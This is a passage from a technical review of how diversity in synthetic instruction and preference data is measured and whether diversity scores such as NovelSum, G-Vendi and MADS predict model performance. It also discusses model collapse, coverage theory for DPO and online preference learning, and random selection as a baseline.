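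The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since a model can stop benefiting from more data without getting worse with every generation. By either account, replacing the original data with synthetic data works badly. Adding synthetic data to the original is safer, but it dilutes the original, which makes up only a tenth of the total after nine synthetic batches of the same size.

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on their own output. These models are much larger than those in most earlier experiments. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and was then pretrained further on them. The prompts were empty or contained the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

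Performance fell slightly in all six settings. The smaller model's average over six benchmarks dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. As a control, training on a billion tokens of real text from the next stage of OLMo-2's pretraining raised the smaller model to 60.6 and left the larger one at 65.3, so the training procedure didn't cause the drops.

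Nakamura and colleagues doubt that lost diversity was the main cause, because their diversity score had no consistent relationship with performance. They point to quality instead, since GPT-4o preferred the original text more often with every round. Their diversity score was average pairwise distance, which is poor at detecting the loss of rare kinds of material, yet it still fell by 7% to 13% between the first and third rounds in every setting. Low quality may well explain most of the damage, but the loss of rare material could also have contributed.

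The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute about accumulation, because none of its settings mixed real and synthetic text. The experiment used raw continuations, whereas instruction pipelines usually add prompts, filters and judges. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that these human-designed parts explain why other studies report that models improve by training on their own output.

### Which generation methods restore variety

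Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several candidates at once, each with a probability. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program then draws one joke according to those probabilities.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted this to fiction. A model wrote each story with placeholders for the names and then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. The chance that two characters shared a name fell by 89% on average. Adding a running count that blocked overused names raised the reduction to 95% but took 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Placeholders alone reduced shared names much less, and Elara was still the most common name for eight of 19 models. The full method also produced many more surnames, which made names look more distinct. When only first names counted, the chance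 of a match was 1.0% instead of 0.4%. The stories became only slightly less similar.

The probabilities stated in Verbalized Sampling may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers to a question. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the simple request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Much of Verbalized Sampling's benefit probably comes from writing the candidates in one list, which keeps the earlier ones in the model's context.

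Forbidding common outputs has drawbacks. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the chance of a match fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but other names, such as Hemlock, became common. The share of characters in English stories with a name from the US register also fell, from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Asking for something unusual can just concentrate the outputs on a different answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

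Personas did better in Azad and Baten's experiments, which used 32 combinations of personality traits. Diversity rose in eight of the nine pairings of model and task, and the diversity of GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 0.18 of the human level to about 0.93. Raising the temperature increased diversity in all nine pairings.

Both results rely on embedding distance, which can rise without new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of the pooled responses rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea took a smaller share, but the prompt rewordings they tested did not increase the number of distinct ideas. A team should therefore also count topics or tasks before concluding that personas have widened its instruction data.

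The evidence for drafting with a base model and improving the drafts with a tuned model is less direct. Base models had much higher entropy in Parikh's tests, and Fortier and colleagues cite work in which base models beat aligned models on tasks that need unpredictable output. But they also showed that a few conventional examples or a helpful opening can make a base model repetitive. So the prompt would have to read like ordinary text, and someone would need to check that the tuned model doesn't turn unusual drafts back into typical ones.

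The method with the most informative test is giving the model separate directions. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had a model propose five broad directions for a task and then generated 30 outputs in each. They compared this with other methods on stories, slogans and alternative uses. Each of three models produced 150 outputs per prompt with each method. All the methods in the table also told the model to make its output stand out from other likely responses or from the earlier outputs it saw.

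To measure how quickly variety accumulated, the researchers clustered the outputs by their embeddings and drew rarefaction curves from random subsamples. The table shows the average number of outputs each method needed to reach the entropy of all 150 outputs from a plain prompt.

| Method | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out, nothing else | 17.9 |
| Five separate directions | 7.4 |
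| Avoid three representative earlier outputs | 23.6 |
| Avoid the model's own earlier output, with or without one or two others | 6.6 to 7.2 |

Seven outputs can fall in at most seven regions, so the plain prompt's 150 outputs had the variety of at most about seven equally common regions. The methods in the last row were slightly faster, but they need a complete first batch to work from. With GPT-5.4, avoiding three earlier outputs used 3.71 times as many tokens as the plain prompt, while separate directions used 1.61 times as many for almost the same gain in embedding distance. The instruction to stand out also increased diversity and used only about 10% more tokens than the plain prompt, so it is a sensible first thing to try. Automatic quality scores did not fall when this instruction was used alone or with directions.

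Allocating outputs equally across directions raises the entropy score by forcing the outputs to be more balanced. The directions also come from the model, so they can have the same gaps as a model-written taxonomy. The curves stop at 150 outputs, far fewer than an instruction dataset needs, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test instructions. A developer could repeat the comparison using labelled tasks instead of embedding clusters.

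## What has to be covered in preference data?

A preference pair teaches a model something only if its two responses differ in a way that matters. So if the generator is repetitive, a developer can collect pairs on thousands of subjects and still teach the model almost the same thing every time, a problem that instruction data doesn't have.

### Prompts, responses and contrasts

A preference dataset has to cover at least prompts, responses and contrasts. A contrast is a reason one response is better than the other. At the bank, one response might be better because it is accurate, because it is short or because it warns the customer about fraud.

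*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) splits a dataset in a similar way, into the distributions of prompts, response pairs and labels. They call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response people choose. If both replies in every pair are formal, no number of labels can show whether customers would prefer an informal reply.

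Each part needs its own index:

- For prompts, the developer can use the same measures as for instructions, such as target coverage against a list or a Hill number of topics.
- For responses, the developer should measure variety within each prompt, for example as the share of prompts whose candidates include every listed kind of answer. Pooling all the responses hides repetition, because answers to 10,000 different questions look varied even if the two answers to each question are nearly identical.
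- For contrasts, someone labels each pair with the main reason for the preference and calculates Hill numbers from the labels. "Better because longer" and "better because shorter" need separate labels.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 pairs on 10,000 different prompts. The better answer differs by length in 95% of pairs and by accuracy in 5%. The effective number of contrasts at order 2 is

1/(0.95² + 0.05²) = 1/0.905 ≈ 1.1

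The contrasts score 2 at order 0, 1.22 at order 1 and 1.1 at order 2. If each prompt counts as its own category, the prompts score 10,000 at every order. Writing another 10,000 prompts in the same way would double the prompts' score without changing the contrasts' scores.

An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss the problem. If the two answers in each accuracy pair are equally long, a rule that chooses by length, and at random when the lengths are equal, would match about 97.5% of the labels.

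The two answers in a real preference pair usually differ in several ways at once. If the accurate answer is always also the longer one, the data can't show whether accuracy or length determined the preference. Separating the two would require some pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one, so a measure of coverage should count combinations of differences as well as single ones.

Movva and colleagues identify contrasts between responses without a predefined list. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This small network describes each difference using a few of 32 learned features. A language model then names each feature from examples, and a regression tests which features predict the preference labels after controlling for length. At least one of a pair's active features matched the annotator's written explanation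 in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The researchers chose the number 32, so it isn't a count of contrasts. A developer could still calculate Hill numbers from how often each feature occurs. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method might therefore never produce a feature for the bank's accuracy contrast, so someone would have to check the facts.

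Only a few kinds of contrast seem to be common in real preference datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, but it was not included in the survey of their stated preferences.

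The mix also varies between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that structured formatting is relevant in over 60% of comparisons from general chatbot arenas, but in under 30% of those in PRISM, a dataset about value-laden topics. Combining datasets can add contrasts, but the labels may conflict. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF, an early dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A count of the contrasts in the combined data would include humour even if its labels largely cancelled out.

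### Coverage in the theory of preference optimisation

Theorists use "coverage" for a different property: whether the data's source gives enough probability to every response that the trained model might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, write this as a limit on a ratio:

π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y

Here μ is the distribution the data's responses come from, and π is a policy, meaning a model's probabilities for each response. If the source gives a response 1% of the time and the trained model gives it 50% of the time, C must be at least 50. If the source never gives that response but the model does, no finite C is large enough.

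Global coverage means that one value of C works for every policy, including one that always gives the same unlikely response. Partial coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, the model before preference training.

Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO, which train directly on a fixed set of pairs, need global coverage to guarantee a good result, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The online method also starts from fixed pairs, but uses them to train a reward model. It then samples responses from the current model and penalises movement away from the reference model.

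A small example shows why the sampling matters. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, so no pair includes a third. DPO treats β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response, where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a policy's implied rewards are 0.01 too low for both responses, the difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the policy fits the pairs perfectly. But with β = 0.1, each response has only e^(−0.1) = 90.5% of its correct probability, and the other 9.5% goes to the third response. An online method would sample that response during training and penalise it.

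In both guarantees, the performance shortfall is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the learned reward's average squared error on the data. The online method's C covers fewer policies, so it is never larger than the other method's and can be much smaller.

Strict global coverage is unrealistic for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, so C would have to be at least that large. DPO can still work because responses share features. Song and colleagues give an example in which the data lacks the best response, but DPO can correctly raise that response's probability from what it learns about the others. The theorem shows only that DPO can fail without global coverage.

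Their practical remedy, HyPO, keeps the offline pairs and adds unlabelled samples from the current model to enforce the penalty. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons when trained with HyPO and 44.4% when trained with DPO. The HyPO model also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 49 instead of 69.

### Later replies to the coverage result

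In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) doubt that DPO would produce the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample. They also show that perfect coverage isn't always enough. In their example, the reference model gives three responses equally often, and people rate one best, one good and one worst. The model being trained has a single adjustable parameter, so making the good response more likely makes the best one less likely, and vice versa.

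If most pairs compare "good" with "worst", DPO makes "good" more likely and "best" less likely. With their rewards, and with the other two comparisons equally common, this happens once more than about 65% of pairs compare "good" with "worst". The result is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that the model can learn accurate rewards on the data, and this model can't represent them. So the balance of comparisons can reverse what a model learns, even when the data includes every response.

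Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that an offline method can work without global coverage. Their version of DPO changes one line of the objective so that the penalty rises much faster when the ratio is large. Its guarantee depends only on how well the data covers the policy the developer hopes to match. The data must include the good behaviour but doesn't have to cover all the bad alternatives.

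*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that coverage can improve during training. In on-policy DPO, each new batch of pairs comes from the current model, whose samples become more informative as it approaches the target. To reach an error of δ, offline training needs on the order of C/δ² pairs, while on-policy training needs about C × ln(1/δ) or a 1/δ² term without C, whichever is larger. The proof covers a simple class of models and assumes that the labels follow people's true preferences.

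### Whether a diversity index can estimate this

The indices in earlier sections don't estimate the density ratio, because they describe only the data, while the ratio also depends on which responses the model produces after training. Good–Turing, for example, estimates how often the data's source would produce a kind of response that isn't in the data, but the trained model could produce such responses far more often.

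A developer can calculate the ratio for individual responses if both models' probabilities are available, but the numbers are hard to use. If the trained model gives each token in a 200-token response a 5% higher probability, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000.

Comparing kinds of response is more practical. Suppose replies that ask the customer for more details make up 1% of the bank's data and 40% of the trained model's output. At least one such reply must then have a ratio of 40 or more. A high ratio for a category is therefore evidence of poor coverage, but a low one doesn't rule it out, because individual replies in the category can still have high ratios.

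Kim and colleagues' own definition of coverage is closer to measuring contrasts between responses. It compares how much responses to the same prompt vary in each feature, or combination of features, under the target policy and in the data. C is the largest ratio between the two. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same model, this variation is half their average squared difference in that feature or combination.

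Suppose each pair in the bank differs by one unit of either length or accuracy, and pairs from the target policy would split evenly between the two. If 5% of the bank's pairs differ in accuracy, C is 0.5/0.05 = 10. If only 1% do, C rises to 50, while the effective number of contrasts at order 2 only falls from 1.10 to 1.02. A developer should therefore report the share of each required contrast as well as the effective number.

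### Pairs from self-rewarding loops

A model that judges its own answers doesn't satisfy Kim and colleagues' assumption about labels, and the answers in its pairs can also become less different from each other. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model based on Llama 2 70B answered prompts and graded its own answers. The best and worst answers to a prompt formed a pair, the next model was trained on these pairs with DPO, and the process repeated. Over three rounds, the models' advantage over the fine-tuned baseline grew in human evaluations.

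*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tracked the chosen and rejected responses over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of them became more alike. DPO updates the model using the difference between the changes that would make each response more likely, so it learns almost nothing from nearly identical responses. Part of the shrinkage may be a good sign, since the rejected responses were also improving.

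The remedy takes rejected responses from the original model when they score lower than the current model's worst. It takes chosen responses from a temporary model trained one step ahead when they score higher than the current model's best. With similar compute, Llama 3.1 8B reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, versus 19.7% for the ordinary loop. But the score gap measures how much better one response is without identifying the reason. If the original model's responses are usually worse in the same way, the pairs could have wide score gaps and still repeat one contrast.

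*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own response. The effective number of contrasts in this loop is exactly one, because the better response is always the one to which the model already assigned the higher probability.

### Choosing pairs for diversity

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested diversity-aware selection in a training loop for maths problems, with Mistral 7B. The method reuses solutions from earlier rounds, removes outliers and then repeatedly adds the solution that increases diversity most. It could make the responses more varied, but every pair still contrasted a correct final answer with an incorrect one. In the ordinary loop, diversity fell over six rounds, and it fell further with 50 samples per question than with 10.

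On GSM8K with 50 samples, the score for distinct word sequences in correct solutions rose from 0.309 to 0.448, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. On MATH, a harder benchmark, diversity also rose, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 50 attempts fell from 60.6% to 58.6%. The added variety apparently didn't help the model solve problems it had been missing.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) builds variety into preference pairs by contrasting the most unusual high-scoring response with the most typical low-scoring one. This should make a model rely less on its most frequent answers, but it could also teach the model to prefer an unusual answer when the usual one is right. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) proposes a selection method that controls for length, which should keep length from becoming an unintended difference between the paired responses.

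Other filters may narrow the range of contrasts in the data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hwanjun Song, 2026) describes margin-based methods, which favour pairs with a clear difference in quality. Such a filter could discard the accuracy pairs the bank most needs, because two fluent answers that differ in one important fact may get similar scores.

### The Community Alignment study

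Selection can't help people whose preferred answer is never among the candidate responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values.

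The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People's values varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people.

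The 41% figure is rough. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a score on one may rest on only seven choices. People's scores would have differed noticeably even if they had chosen at random, so some of the human variation is probably chance. The models also wrote their own answers, while people chose from a set designed to vary.

The evidence on candidate responses is stronger because it doesn't depend on that comparison. The researchers drew four responses per prompt from each model and checked whether at least one expressed a given value. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help. The researchers then tried what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which they asked for all four responses in one call and told the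 model to represent diverse values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

To test the effect on training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge choose the response closer to a given value. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled candidates barely moved towards that value, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the candidates were negatively correlated and came from one model, the fine-tuned models beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the test shows that models can learn the judge's preferences from these candidates, but not whether people would prefer the fine-tuned models' responses.

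The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons. Movva and colleagues found that its response pairs differ more in topics and values but have a fairly consistent style, whereas PRISM's pairs differ more in style, tone and willingness to answer. The instruction therefore changed how the paired responses differ, and there is no reason to expect it to add differences in accuracy.

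It also seems to have created a misleading one. Responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A model could learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it. Developers can look for missing or accidental contrasts before they pay for labels, because this requires only the responses.

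## Do diversity scores predict how well a trained model performs?

Most developers who measure diversity want a better model, so they need to know whether datasets with higher scores produce better models. Testing this requires training a separate model on each of many datasets of equal size and similar quality. Two studies from 2025 did this on a large scale, and each proposed a new score that predicted performance better than existing ones.

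### NovelSum

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. Most came from a pool of about 396,000 examples that combined three public instruction datasets. Some selection methods picked items far apart in embedding space, while others sampled evenly from clusters or at random. The researchers also made low-diversity datasets by repeating between 1 and 5,000 examples until they had 10,000. They scored each model by adding up its standardised results on MT-bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks on which GPT-4 judges the answers. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 datasets.

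Their measure, NovelSum, adds up the novelty of every item in a dataset. The novelty of item i is

vᵢ = Σⱼ (1/rᵢⱼ)^α × σⱼ^β × dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between items i and j, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank among i's neighbours, with 1 for the nearest. The density factor σⱼ is one divided by the sum of the distances from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool. The main experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.5.

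The rank term gives near neighbours more weight, which penalises copies. If a dataset contains 100 copies of an item, each copy has 99 neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest different item has a weight of 1/100. The density term gives small differences more weight in crowded subjects such as maths and code, where a model can learn different things from similar-looking items. For example, σ is 1 if an item's ten neighbours are each at a distance of 0.1, and 0.25 if they are each at 0.4. With β = 0.5, the same distance counts twice as much in the crowded region. NovelSum scores from different pools aren't comparable, because σ depends on the pool.

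The table gives the average of the Pearson and Spearman (rank) correlations between each score and performance.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Entropy over clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Cluster Inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi Score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

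Facility location measures how closely a dataset matches every item in the pool. Its failure to predict performance on Qwen has a fairly clear explanation. K-Center-Greedy, which repeatedly adds the item farthest from those already chosen, was the best-performing selection method but got the lowest facility location score. A dataset of 1,000 examples, each repeated ten times, also scored higher than 10,000 distinct random examples.

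NovelSum's correlation with performance depends heavily on its two exponents, α and β. On Llama, removing the rank term (α = 0) lowers the correlation from 0.97 to 0.55, and doubling α lowers it to 0.81. Setting β to 0 gives 0.91, and setting it to 1 gives 0.76, the same as adding up the distances. Yang and colleagues don't report using separate datasets to choose the exponents, so 0.97 is probably optimistic, and the 0.90 on Qwen is a fairer estimate.

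The mix of datasets also makes the test easier. At least 24 of the 53 Llama datasets consisted of deliberate copies, and much of a score's correlation with performance can come from detecting that heavy copying. A harder test uses only the five methods that chose distinct items from the combined pool. Based on the published averages for these methods, the rank correlation with performance on Llama is 0.9 for NovelSum and 0.1 for the Vendi Score. On Qwen, it is 0.7 for NovelSum and 0.9 for the Vendi Score. Five averages are too few to show which score is better, but NovelSum clearly doesn't have a consistent advantage in this comparison. The Vendi results also need some caution because the published scores reach 25 million for 10,000 items, and a standard Vendi Score can't exceed the number of items.

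Differences in quality may also explain part of the correlation. Some datasets came from other sources, including Dolly, which company employees wrote. On Qwen, 10,000 distinct Dolly examples gave a combined score of −0.49, slightly worse than the −0.43 from 100 pool examples repeated 100 times each. Yang and colleagues assume that average quality doesn't differ much between sources, but a difference in quality seems at least as likely as a lack of diversity to explain Dolly's score.

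### G-Vendi

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han et al., 2025) measures diversity with gradients instead of embeddings. An example's loss gradient describes how the model's weights should change to reduce the model's error on that example. Training on one example lowers the error on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Two examples with similar gradients therefore change the model in much the same way, even if they share no words.

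Their score, G-Vendi, takes three steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient in a small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which needs no extra training.
2. Scale every gradient to length one and compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products.
3. Calculate the Vendi Score from the similarities between these lists.

Jung and colleagues generated all the data with one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to keep quality similar across datasets. It produced 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers drew 300 subsets of 10,000 to 100,000 items and trained small models on them. They measured average accuracy on seven unseen benchmarks per task, relative to the same model trained on the full pool.

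On the largest subsets, G-Vendi's rank correlation with performance was 0.90 for maths and 0.89 for inference. A Vendi Score from a large embedding model reached 0.75 for maths and 0.84 for inference. A measure based on the reasoning skills that language models identified in each problem reached 0.81 for maths. G-Vendi's advantage is considerable on maths but small on inference.

The correlation depends on the choice of proxy. On maths subsets of 10,000 items, it was 0.90 with the usual proxy and 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only 0.77 with a version of the Qwen proxy without instruction tuning. Jung and colleagues also trained three other models on five of the subsets, and more diverse data again gave better results. Neither this study nor the NovelSum one trained a model with more than eight billion parameters, so the correlations may not hold for much larger models.

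### Many reasoning patterns or many personas

The most informative experiment in Jung and colleagues' study compares two ways of making maths problems diverse. The same model wrote both datasets, using example problems as seeds and a persona for each new problem. One dataset used many seeds and few personas, which should give it many reasoning patterns. The other used few seeds and many personas, which should vary the topics and phrasing more than the reasoning.

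| | Many reasoning patterns | Many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Seed problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Performance with 10,000 items | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Embedding Vendi Score | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Performance with 50,000 items | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi | 104 | 88 |
| Embedding Vendi Score | 30.8 | 31.2 |

The dataset with many reasoning patterns gave much better results than the persona dataset. Even 10,000 of its problems gave better results than 50,000 from the persona dataset. The embedding Vendi Score nevertheless ranked it lower, though at 50,000 items the two embedding scores were too close to separate, given the variation between runs.

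Both scores use the same formula, so the reversal comes from how they represent the items. Suppose the bank generates 1,000 fraud reports from customers with different jobs and home towns, and every answer gives the same three steps. Embeddings would probably reflect the jobs and towns, while gradients should mostly reflect the repeated answer. If the bank wants a model to resolve different kinds of fraud, the gradient-based score is more relevant. If the model has to recognise fraud however customers describe it, variation in the reports could matter more than these maths results suggest.

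The experiment compares only one pair of datasets, both about maths, and 10,000 seed problems probably cover more mathematical topics and reasoning patterns than 100 do. Still, the difference in performance is large, and it is a good reason not to treat a higher embedding score from persona prompts as evidence of better training data.

### Activation tags in MADS

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADS*, used a third representation, the activations of neurons inside a language model. Their study tests the same idea as G-Vendi, that a model's internal response to an item is more informative than a text embedding, but it isn't a replication. For each token in an instruction, they recorded which neurons in a given layer responded strongly and called this set an activation tag. They removed rare tags, then chose instructions that together covered all the remaining ones. If several instructions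 had the same tag at the same strength, they chose the one with the most tags overall.

MADS selected 15% of Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of 52,002 instructions. The average cosine similarity between items was 0.251, almost the same as the 0.241 for ClusterClip, which selects data from clusters of text embeddings. But the MADS selection contained 757,000 distinct activation tags, while the ClusterClip selection contained 425,000. Here too, the measured diversity depends on the representation, but the comparison doesn't show which representation is better, because MADS selects for activation tags.

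The training results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Llama 2 7B scored 5.1% higher on average when trained on the MADS selection than on the full dataset, while the gain for ClusterClip was 1.3%. About half of the 5.1% comes from one programming benchmark, where the model answered four more of the 164 problems correctly. When Bai and colleagues applied MADS to another dataset, WizardLM, the gain over training on the full dataset was only 0.8% with 10% of the data and 0.3% with 15%.

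Two further tests suggest that most of MADS's advantage over random selection came from preferring instructions with many tags, which Bai and colleagues interpret as complexity, rather than from covering the tags. A random selection with the same distribution of instruction lengths as the MADS selection gained 2.3%, more than six of the seven named baselines. A selection that covered the tags but used a random instruction for each one gained only 2.0%. The main comparison has no ordinary random selection, so it's unclear how much of the 2.3% came from length and how much from training on less data.

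### Why random selection is hard to beat

Random selection is a strong baseline. In the NovelSum experiments on Llama, it had a combined score of 1.20, compared with 1.05 for one diversity-based method and 1.25 to 1.32 for the three others. A developer who compares a new selection method only with other elaborate methods could easily miss how well random selection performs.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared random selection with five scores that favour difficult examples, using three multiple-choice datasets, two models and subsets of 1% to 75% of the data. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. To explain this, they grouped the training items into clusters and measured how much each subset's cluster shares differed from those of the full dataset. Random subsets always differed least.

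Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this difference and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. However, these correlations appear to combine subsets of all sizes. A larger subset is closer to the full dataset and usually gives better accuracy, so size alone could produce a negative correlation.

A more direct test comes from a method that divides the data into as many clusters as items required and takes one item from each. On the three original datasets, this method roughly matched random selection and only occasionally beat it. On Tülu 3, a mixture of data from many domains, it outperformed every other method when only a small percentage of the data was selected. This makes sense because a random sample roughly keeps the proportions of its source. If the source is well balanced, a coverage method can improve little on random selection, but a small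 random sample from an unbalanced mixture may contain almost nothing from the rarer domains.

Staying close to the source isn't always best, though. Based on the entropy figures from Yang and colleagues, random selection covered the equivalent of about 890 equally common clusters out of 1,000, while K-Center-Greedy covered only about 630. Yet K-Center-Greedy gave slightly better results on Llama and clearly better ones on Qwen. The disagreement may come from the tests. Pandia and colleagues used validation questions from the same datasets as the training examples, which gave a representative sample an obvious advantage. MT-bench and AlpacaEval are separate from the training pool, so unusual examples could be more useful.

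Evidence from other settings is mixed. In *EvoSelect* (2026), which selects synthetic data for specific tasks, choosing by diversity alone gave inconsistent results, often worse than training on all the data. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) reports that a method designed to increase diversity beat random selection by about three percentage points in pre-training. Randomly sampling the high-quality part of the same web data gained only 0.2 points, so quality filtering alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Random selection may simply be a weaker baseline for web text than for a curated instruction dataset.

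### Size, quality, length and difficulty

The value of diversity depends partly on whether the tests resemble the training data. On unseen maths benchmarks, Jung and colleagues found that models trained on 10,000 diverse items often outperformed models trained on 100,000 less diverse items from the same pool. On tests from the two datasets that had supplied the seed problems, the size of the training set mattered more. Very low diversity still hurt performance there, but with 100,000 items, raising the G-Vendi score above about 40 didn't necessarily help.

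Havrilla and colleagues similarly concluded in their 2024 survey that quality mainly helps on familiar tests, diversity mainly helps on unfamiliar ones, and a suitable level of complexity helps on both. They describe an experiment with more than 1,600 types of instruction in which adding types improved results on unseen tasks, but using more than 64 examples per type had little or no effect. In another study they cover, more diverse data didn't improve the average result on AlpacaEval but did improve answers to the hardest questions. A developer who looks only at the average score can therefore miss the benefit they wanted from diversity.

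Quality and diversity can also work against each other. Havrilla and colleagues describe a project that used ChatGPT's ratings to cut the Alpaca dataset from 52,000 examples to 9,000. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the smaller set, but the model got worse at coding because the filter had also reduced diversity. Across datasets with different filters, diversity scores may correlate weakly or even negatively with performance, even though diversity itself is useful.

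A diversity score that favours long answers could look more useful than it is, because response length can itself predict performance. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared several measures on datasets of 10,000 items. Response length had a correlation of 0.73 with performance, while the best measure of instruction diversity had a correlation of 0.42. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, divided examples into groups with roughly equal numbers of tokens and trained a model on each. The share of an example taken up by its response predicted the results better than common quality measures did.

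A high correlation doesn't rule out these other causes. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between its diversity score and accuracy on school maths problems, but from only seven synthetic datasets. The datasets differed in how much of their seed data came from the benchmark's own training set, so diversity and closeness to the test changed together, and the correlation can't separate their effects. The best of the seven did beat the original training set, which suggests that diverse seeds helped.

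Scoring examples one at a time can also hide differences between datasets. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) created groups of synthetic examples that differed in composition but had nearly the same average value when each example was scored separately. They measured each group's value by training a model with it and checking the change in error on a small reference set. The groups varied much more by this measure, so a dataset's value isn't the sum of its examples' separate values.

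Selecting groups by this direct measure gave a relative gain of 16.9% on free-form tasks in the pre-training experiment, compared with 6.3% for item-by-item scores and 4.7% for random selection. On multiple-choice tasks, all three methods gained about 4% to 5%. Most of the free-form advantage came from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, where it disappeared when the groups were twice as large. The case for including free-form tests is reasonable, but this gain doesn't look very stable.

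Diversity scores also have mixed success at predicting performance outside language models. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) studied handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Image and metadata scores that used only the dataset had limited correlation with classifier performance, while a measure that compares images with a reference set did better.

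A team that wants to know whether a diversity score predicts its own assistant's performance should compare datasets of the same size from the same source, with similar quality ratings and response lengths. The comparison should include several random selections, and some of the test requests should be unlike the training data. Datasets with deliberately duplicated examples are a useful check, but the team should also report the correlation between score and performance without them.

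### When the score becomes the selection target

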